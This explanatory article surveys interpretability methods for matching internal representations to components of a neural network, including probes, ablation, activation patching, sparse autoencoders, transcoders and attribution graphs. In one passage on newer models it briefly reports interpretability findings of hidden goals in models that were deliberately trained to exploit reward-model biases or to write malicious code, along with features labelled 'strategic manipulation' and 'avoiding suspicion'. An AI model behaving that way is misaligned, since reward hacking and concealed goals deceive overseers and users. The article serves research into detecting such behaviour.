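# How Internal Representations Are Matched to the Structure of a Neural Network

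## Representations, components and the evidence that links them

An internal representation is a pattern of activity in a neural network that carries information about something, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. A component is a part of the network, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer or some of the weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, try to match the two by finding which components hold a given piece of information and which ones compute with it. They have to investigate this because developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

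*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes one approach that divides a network into parts and looks for the role of each, and another that starts from a human concept and looks for the part that corresponds to it. Both approaches produce claims that a certain component carries certain information, and both need a way to check those claims.

### The parts of a transformer

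Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a score, called a logit, to every token that could come next. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) test models on unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the next word should be "have" rather than "has". The model must use the fact that "secretaries", several tokens back, is plural.

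At each token's position the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. It begins as an embedding, a list that the model looks up for that token. Every layer then reads the stream and adds something to it:

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is the stream after layer i, a(i) is the output of the layer's attention heads and m(i) is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a block of neurons). Apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the final stream is the sum of the embedding and every component's output, so it makes sense to ask what a single component contributed. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but passes information between layers.

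Only attention heads move information between positions. At "cars", a head computes a query from the stream and compares it with keys computed at the earlier positions. This comparison produces attention weights that sum to one, and the head uses them to add a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream at "cars". Elhage and colleagues show that the query and key matrices determine where a head reads from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what it copies. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own result to the stream. Because the model predicts the verb at "cars", at least one head must bring the grammatical number of "secretaries" forward.

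MLP neurons work on one position at a time. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, which gives a single number, the neuron's activation. It then adds a fixed list of numbers to the stream, multiplied by that activation. For the whole block, with h for the stream,

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where σ is the nonlinear function. There are a great many neurons. Elhage and colleagues note that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. This crowding is one reason to take seriously the hypothesis of superposition, on which networks store more features than they have neurons, along overlapping directions.

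The matrices and the constants b₁ and b₂ are weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input, whereas the network computes new activations for each input. For example, the activations carry the information that a particular sentence has a plural subject, while the general ability to make verbs agree with subjects lies in the weights. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the field has concentrated on activations and paid little attention to how the weights produce the structure found there. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses "representation" and "activation" as synonyms. It helps to keep them apart, since an activation is a number and a representation is a pattern of such numbers together with what the pattern carries information about.

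### What a match asserts

Saying that a head represents the grammatical number of the subject means that the head's activity varies with that number and that the rest of the network uses that activity in its computation. Barez and colleagues include both conditions in their definition of a feature, whose activation must be "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the concept. Evidence for the first condition is much easier to get than evidence for the second.

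*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence into three levels taken from the study of causation, from lowest to highest: association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next. If a classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal can be read from that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute it. If replacing the activations makes the model refuse more often, the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested, though it may not be the only mechanism, and the effect may not extend to new kinds of prompt.

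The same authors annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could interpret roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence supports. They graded the claims by their verbs, such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely. The figure is therefore better evidence that the vocabulary is unsettled than that the results are wrong, which is also the authors' interpretation.

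### Evidence from observation

The weakest evidence linking a component to a concept is that the component responds to it. A researcher runs a large set of texts through the model, collects those on which the component is most active, and looks for what they have in common. This method is useful for generating hypotheses but tests them poorly. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same direction in the activations very different meanings, depending on which dataset the examples came from. They also note that the method tends to yield plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions.

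A probe is more systematic. It is a small classifier that takes a component's activations as input and learns to predict a label, for instance "singular" or "plural". If it does well on new sentences, the information is present in a form the probe can read. The result is still an association, because a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. (How to guard against a probe that does the work itself is a separate matter.)

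A network with two hidden units is enough to show the gap. Suppose it receives two binary inputs, x1 and x2, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that they agree in 90% of cases. The hidden units copy the inputs, so h1 = x1 and h2 = x2. The output copies h1 and does not depend on h2.

Someone who knows only the activations will find that h2 predicts the output 90% of the time. They will also find that h2 holds x2 perfectly, so a probe for x2 scores 100% on a unit that the output ignores. More data of the same kind would not expose the mistake. And if x1 and x2 agreed in every case, h1 and h2 would be impossible to tell apart by observation. Intervening on the units separates them at once:

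| Test | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output from the unit | 100% correct | 90% correct |
| Set the unit to zero | Output changes in half the cases | Output never changes |
| Set the unit to its average, 0.5 | Output is 0.5 in every case | Output never changes |
| Give the unit its value from an input where x1 and x2 are both reversed | Output flips every time | Output never changes |

### Ablation

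The middle two rows of the table are ablations, which remove a component's contribution to see what changes. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. If the behaviour gets worse, it depended on something the component was doing.

The choice of replacement value affects what an ablation measures. Zero has no special meaning for most components. If a neuron's activation normally lies between 5 and 6, setting it to zero puts the rest of the network in a state that never occurred in training, and the resulting damage may be poor evidence of what the neuron does. Mean ablation keeps the network closer to its normal state. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that it also removes only the information that varies across the dataset. For example, if the dataset consists of English sentences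 that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, mean ablation removes that distinction but keeps whatever marks the text as English.

A component's average value can also be unnatural. In the two-unit network, no real input gives h1 its mean value of 0.5. Resample ablation avoids this by replacing the component's value with its value on another input drawn from the dataset, then averaging the results over many draws. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that this is quite different from mean ablation, which measures the effect of an average activation rather than the average of many effects. Setting h1 to its mean always gives an output of 0.5, while resampling gives 0 or 1 and the output is still right half the time. Both results are valid, but they measure different things, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) warns that researchers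 often leave such choices implicit.

### Activation patching

Activation patching, the last row of the table, replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a different input that the researcher chooses. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with factual recall. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace one component's activation with the saved one, and measure how much the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" change. Repeating this for each component shows which ones process information about the landmark.

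Patching is stronger evidence than ablation because the hypothesis has to predict a particular change. Almost any serious damage to a model will make it worse at recalling "Rome", but far fewer interventions will make it favour "Paris". The choice of prompts also determines which components the experiment can detect. Both prompts here are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so patching components that deal only with those shared facts will change nothing. A patch from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead pick out components that track the language.

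Patching results also depend on the direction of the patch. In noising, the researcher puts activations from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean one to see which patches break the behaviour. In denoising, they put clean activations into a corrupted run to see which patches restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda treat noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient, and they use two small circuits to show that the two tests can give different results. If component C needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If C can work with either A or B, restoring one is enough to bring the behaviour back, and corrupting only one does not break it.

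Real models contain arrangements of the second kind. When researchers disable certain attention heads, backup heads that had been doing little take over part of the job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that the backup makes up about 0.7 of the lost effect, so an ablation would show less than a third of an important head's effect. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing. It is conclusive in the two-unit network only because we know the whole wiring. Joshi and colleagues set a stricter standard for necessity. They treat it as a claim about what would have happened on a specific input, which an average over many prompts cannot establish, although they recommend running both kinds of patch as a practical step towards it.

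### Scoring a group of components

Most behaviours involve many components, so researchers often propose a circuit, a small set of components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Two scores say how good the proposal is. Both need a metric m for the behaviour, commonly the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one ("have" minus "has"). Arora and colleagues define the scores as

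Faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness(C) = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

with every m averaged over a dataset. M is the full model. For m(C) the researcher mean-ablates everything outside the circuit C, for m(C̄) they mean-ablate the circuit itself and leave the rest working, and for m(∅) they mean-ablate everything. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour by itself, and a completeness of 0, because nothing of the behaviour survives without it. (The name is confusing, since a lower score means a more complete circuit.)

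In the two-unit network, let m be the average output when x1 is 1 minus the average output when x1 is 0. The full network has m = 1, and ablating both units gives m = 0. The circuit containing only h1 then has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, and the circuit containing only h2 has faithfulness 0 and completeness 1.

Sharkey and colleagues report that faithfulness scores depend on how the researcher carries out the ablation, and that a circuit which matches the model well on average can match it badly on individual prompts. Some heads lower the model's score for the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can appear to recover all of the model's performance, or more, while missing half of the components that help. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure effects with logit differences rather than probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point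 or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can also raise the logit difference by lowering the score of the wrong answer.

### A cheap estimate of the patching effect

Exact patching takes a separate run of the model for each component and each pair of prompts. A large model may have billions of candidates if one counts finely enough, as *AtP* (2024) points out. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients, a technique known as attribution patching. The gradient says how fast the metric changes as an activation moves slightly from its current value. If a is the activation on the prompt being run and a′ is the activation on the other prompt, then

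true effect = m(a′) − m(a)

estimated effect = (gradient of m at a) · (a′ − a)

The estimate assumes that the slope at a stays constant from a to a′. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute it for every component at once, or for every connection between components, as in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023).

A linear approximation is exact for the two-unit network, where the gradient is 1 for h1 and 0 for h2. If the output were instead 1 when h1 is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the slope would be zero at both h1 = 0 and h1 = 1. The estimated effect of patching h1 from one of these values to the other would then be zero, even though the patch would always flip the output.

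Real models vary greatly in how far they depart from the straight line. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimates with exact patching for fourteen combinations of model and task. On the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. They trace most of the error to nonlinear steps later in the network, which a gradient taken at the patched component cannot capture. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found no significant correlation between estimated and true effects in one model (r = 0.089).

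The usual remedy is to check the largest estimates by exact patching. This catches components ranked too high, but it may miss those ranked too low, like the GPT-2 head. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use some of the exact measurements on a representative sample instead, then shift all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. On the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% for the same running time. Gradient estimates are useful for listing candidates, but a claim about any one component still needs exact patching.

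### Where researchers disagree

To use any of these tools, researchers must first decide what counts as a component, and they have defended five choices. Some use learned directions in activation space, each a weighted combination of many neurons. Others argue that individual neurons are good enough units. A third group uses attention heads joined in circuits, a fourth uses the variables of a proposed algorithm, held in subspaces of the activations, and a fifth uses parts of the weights. Whichever component they choose, researchers disagree about whether the network uses the information that can be read from it, and whether a successful test has found structure in the network or imposed it. They also disagree about whether a network has one correct mapping or many, and whether knowing where something is represented shows where to change it.

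## The case for learned directions in activation space

A direction in activation space assigns a fixed weight to each activation in a layer. To read it, a researcher multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Researchers who favour learned directions think networks seldom store a concept in a single neuron, so they train a second network to find the right directions.

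### The argument from superposition

The argument for learned directions starts from three premises. A language model needs more concepts than it has neurons, because the text it predicts mentions a vast number of people, places and ideas. Only a few of those concepts matter at any one point in a text. And many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Under superposition, each neuron would take part in storing many concepts, which would explain how all three premises can be true. In that case, neurons are the wrong units of analysis, and researchers have to learn the right ones from data.

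In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on synthetic data to see when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The networks did so when the features were sparse, meaning that few were active at once. The directions representing the features formed regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons.

The triangle is simple enough to work through. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must hold three concepts, A, B and C. Treat the two activations as coordinates in a plane, and give each concept a direction 120 degrees from the other two:

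A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of whichever concepts are active. Reading a concept means multiplying these activations by the matching coordinates of its direction and adding the results. An active concept gives a reading of 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others, since −0.5 is the cosine of 120 degrees. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, can remove this interference:

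| Active concepts | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With A and B active, the readings still identify the right concepts, but at half strength. With all three active, the directions cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if concepts seldom occur together. If each concept is active in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together in 0.7% of inputs, but if each is active in half the inputs, two or more are active together in half of them.

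The neurons in this layer are hard to interpret even though each of the three concepts has its own direction. The first neuron's activation is 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, while the second neuron's is 0 for A, 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C. Real layers have far more than two dimensions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so each active concept disturbs the others much less than in this two-dimensional example.

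None of this proves that language models rely on superposition. The synthetic features were sparse by design, and neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. More direct evidence comes from looking for such directions in real models.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active features out of a large learned set. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version as

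h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here x is the list of activations. The encoder (W_E and b_E) computes one number for each feature, and the ReLU sets negative numbers to zero to give h. Each column of W_D is a learned direction. The decoder multiplies each column by the corresponding number in h and adds the results to give x̂, the reconstructed activations.

The first term of the loss penalises the difference between the real and the rebuilt activations. The second adds up the numbers in h, so training favours solutions in which most features are zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Training uses no predefined list of concepts. Some newer designs enforce sparsity differently. TopK, for instance, keeps a fixed number of the largest values in h and sets the rest to zero.

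After training, a researcher labels a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Karvonen and colleagues check a label by having a language model use it to predict which other texts will activate the feature. The first SAEs, on small transformers, found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. Researchers then scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

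### Transcoders

An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how an MLP turned one set of activations into another. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure, but is trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reported that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared the two in an image-generating model and found that transcoders had a similar or slightly better balance of sparsity and accuracy in all six places tested.

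Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method around the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With x(ℓ) for the stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) for the feature activations there and ŷ(ℓ) for the predicted MLP output,

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

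JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. The loss is the sum of the squared errors at all layers and a sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues trained versions with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer model, and up to 30 million on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Explanations are shorter when features can write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders reduced this path to features in the first layer.

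Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with the largest cross-layer transcoder. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. This is a fairly hard test, because they had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident. They also compared transcoders with the model's own neurons, ignoring weak neuron activations. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than the neurons on every measure, and the cross-layer kind did best.

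### Attribution graphs

Because the replacement agrees with the model only half the time, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt. They add back the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs as "error nodes", and fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their values in the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original.

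It is also easy to take apart. Before its threshold is applied — that is, before the JumpReLU — each feature's value is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens of the prompt and the error nodes. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is its effect on t per unit of activation, added up over all the direct paths between them. An attribution graph has these features, tokens, errors and output logits as its nodes and the contributions as its edges. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then group related features by hand.

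Attribution graphs cover one prompt at a time because of superposition. Overlapping directions give almost every pair of features a nonzero connection, including pairs that are never active together. The connections between those pairs don't affect the model's behaviour, but they clutter any map of the whole network. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) give this as the main reason for studying attribution graphs.

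### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out the state first.

The graph contained groups of features for Dallas, for Texas, for the word "capital", for saying a capital, and for saying "Austin". The Dallas features activated the Texas features, which combined with the "capital" features to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly.

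Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model, suppressing one group of features at a time by setting their activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened those for saying a capital and left the Texas features largely intact. When the researchers suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model's answer was no longer a capital.

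In the most telling test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", as the hypothesis predicted.

The researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring any of these effects, so the result is harder to explain as a story fitted afterwards. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, however. The intervention holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the changes in the model's answers are better evidence. Some other swaps needed stronger interventions, particularly those that replaced Texas with something other than a US state.

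The example was also selected from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. The result also doesn't show that only learned features would reveal the Texas step, since Arora and colleagues have found steps of this kind with individual neurons.

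### Evidence from newer models

Researchers have since applied these methods to much more capable models. Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs and SAE features in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. It also trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that model's system card. The feature labels included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These labels are suggestive enough to follow up, but they are weaker evidence about mechanism than the swap of Texas for California.

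In 2026, Anthropic's researchers noted in the Transformer Circuits Thread that SAEs treat each token position separately, so even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. Many of these concern syntax or particular word choices, which makes the ones relevant to safety hard to find.

The strongest recent evidence that directions matter comes from a method that does not train a dictionary of features at all. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens and applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer ℓ, the lens measures how a small change in the residual stream h at position t would alter the final stream at that position and later ones, then averages over positions and 1,000 prompts:

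J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J(ℓ) by the matrix that turns the final stream into logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A strong reading along the "Texas" direction, for example, means that the activations would make the model more likely, on average across contexts, to output "Texas" now or later.

Suppressing the part of the activations that these directions describe impaired the model's more complex internal reasoning, but the model could still write fluently and parse its input. The lens also revealed hidden goals in two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that exploited the biases of its reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code.

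These directions were chosen for their effect on words, so that effect is expected. Their definition doesn't guarantee that the model also needs them for reasoning, so the reasoning result is good evidence that the model uses them. No sparsity penalty shaped the directions, so the finding does not depend on the SAE's loss. But the lens only covers concepts that a single token can name, and most of the model's features lie outside the space it describes. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, by an outside author, reproduces a small example on an open model.

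### What the features miss

Transcoders do not fully reproduce the activations they imitate. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token. For some prompts, the missing part contains what researchers need to explain the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which represent the missing part, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. In image classifiers, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that replacing late layers changed accuracy little, but accuracy fell when transcoders replaced every layer for all parts of the image.

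Defenders can reply that the error nodes at least show how much is missing and that larger dictionaries miss less, but a smaller error does not guarantee better features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with synthetic activations built to have superposition. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 at a time. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct sparsity and number of features.

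When some directions occurred much more often than others, as happens in real data, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. So the directions can be found in favourable conditions, but good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found them. (The same researchers found that SAEs with partly random components score nearly as well as ordinary ones on standard tests of real models.)

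Attribution graphs also show what information an attention head moved, but not why it attended where it did. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, but not that the model attended there because the word before it was "Aunt". Anthropic published a method for adding this information to the graphs in July 2025, according to *Transformer Circuits Thread*, RSS Parrot's feed of Anthropic's interpretability research.

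### Splitting and absorption

The features a dictionary does contain may divide concepts in unhelpful ways. In feature splitting, one concept is spread across several narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became narrower as the transcoder grew, so enlarging the dictionary to reduce its error makes splitting worse.

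In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. A feature for words that start with S might respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%, because more specific features respond to those words instead. Karvonen and colleagues trace this to the sparsity penalty. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with features for "pig" and "mammal" needs two active features whenever a text mentions a pig. If it learns "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead, it needs only one. A researcher who ablates the apparent "mammal" feature will then leave the model's representation of pigs as mammals intact.

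Suppose the concepts A, B and C in the two-neuron layer are each either fully on or off, and at most two are on at once. An SAE with three features, one per concept, cannot rebuild both the single concepts and the pairs exactly. An SAE with six features, one for each concept and one for each pair, can rebuild every case exactly with at most one active feature. The larger SAE is more accurate and sparser, but it describes a layer with three concepts as if there were six. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large SAE could rebuild everything with one active feature at a time without explaining anything.

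Ameisen and colleagues deal with splitting by grouping features by hand, which is laborious and probably loses information. Matryoshka SAEs, a more systematic remedy, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. Each small dictionary must reconstruct the activations on its own, which encourages it to keep general concepts. Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that the Matryoshka version did best on five of eight measures, including absorption, despite slightly worse reconstruction for a given sparsity, and that its advantage grew with size. But it was also one of the three designs that recovered so few directions in the synthetic test, so its lower absorption doesn't show that its features are the right ones.

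### Concepts that do not fit on a line

A direction has only one dimension, and some concepts may need more. For example, a network could represent the last digit of a number by placing the ten digits around a circle, 36 degrees apart, and add two digits by adding their angles. For 6 and 9 this gives 216 + 324 = 540 degrees, which is the same angle as 180 degrees, the position of 5. The circle takes up two dimensions, and no single direction within it represents the digit.

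Some evidence suggests that models do this. Kantamneni and Tegmark, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found small subspaces that track a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only those subspaces preserved much of the model's ability to add. According to RSS Parrot's summary, Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025) also found geometric structure behind a counting task.

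When Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59, some of its transcoder's features behaved like entries in an addition table. One responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promoted answers ending in 5. Others tracked the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. They concede that some of the less important features with a repeating pattern may be artefacts of an underlying periodic representation.

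Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, replies that many separate features may approximate a curved shape accurately, which would make the description longer than necessary but not wrong. This is convincing as an account of what the activations contain, since ten directions can mark ten points on a circle, but weaker as an account of how the network computes. If the network adds digits by adding angles, a table with an entry for each pair of digits may give the right answers without describing the single rule that produces them.

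### The right output by the wrong mechanism

That worry applies to transcoders in general. A transcoder has a different functional form from the MLP it imitates, with many more units and few of them active, so it can match the MLP's outputs through a different computation. It may therefore describe a computation that the MLP never performs, whereas the risk with an SAE is that it reconstructs activations badly and so describes them poorly.

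Olah shows this with a network that computes absolute values. Two neurons are enough for each input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly this. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with the first three inputs set to 1 and the rest to 0. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this repeated example and produced its output directly. It also changed the ordinary features for those three inputs so that they stayed inactive on that example. The original network has no such special case, but the transcoder learned one because the sparsity penalty is lower when one feature is active instead of three.

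A possible fix is to train the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In Olah's example, this removed the memorised feature but left some others slightly distorted. An exact match may be undesirable in a real model, where superposition blurs the Jacobian. Olah also argues that a transcoder has limited room to go wrong because it has to predict the network's true state after every layer.

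A cross-layer transcoder has more room to misrepresent the network's computation, because its features can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows, in a small logical network with a known mechanism, that the transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step routes that gives the same result, and that common sparsity penalties encourage this. This bias would tend to hide an intermediate step such as Texas, so it does not account for the two-step route from Dallas to Austin. But it could exaggerate the importance of the direct route between them.

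Measurements suggest that attribution graphs match the original model fairly well over short distances. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Some researchers hope to avoid this problem by decomposing the network's own weights instead of training a substitute for its computation, and have compared their results with transcoders.

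## The case for individual neurons

Unlike learned directions, neurons are already part of the network, so researchers can study them without a second network. This avoids error nodes and the risk that a substitute reaches the right output by a different mechanism. In 2026, several groups argued that the usual objection to neurons, that they are too hard to interpret, rests on old models, weak tools and a few misread examples.

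### Why researchers turned away from neurons

The first systematic attempts to label neurons used image models. For *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues collected images in which people had outlined and labelled things like objects, parts and materials. They marked the regions of each image where a unit was most active, then compared these with the regions that carried each label:

overlap = area in both regions / area in either region

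A unit counted as a lamp detector if, across the whole dataset, its active regions overlapped enough with the regions labelled "lamp". Many units matched a label this way. When the researchers rotated the layer's axes at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones, they found far fewer matches.

However, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, according to the Alignment Forum essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

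The best-known counterexample comes from *Zoom In* (2020), in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. They also described a circuit in which a car detector fed into several neurons that otherwise responded to dogs. They interpreted this circuit, the original example of superposition, as storing the car feature in the dog neurons, from which later layers could recover it.

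Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic's researchers scored the median neuron in a small one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. By then, many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders.

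### Why the nonlinearity singles out neurons

A theoretical reason to expect neurons to differ from other directions is that the nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron's value separately. For example, if two neurons receive the values (1, −1), a ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same pair becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result depends on the choice of axes, so the neurons are not interchangeable with rotated directions.

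The architecture doesn't favour any particular axes for the MLP's output, because later components read it from the residual stream through matrices. If we rotated the stream's axes and all the matrices to match, the model would compute the same thing (leaving aside some details of normalisation). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call axes that the architecture does favour a privileged basis. MLP activations have a privileged basis, which makes training more likely to align concepts with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

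Many current models, including the Llama and Qwen models in the studies below, use a more complicated neuron with a gate:

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

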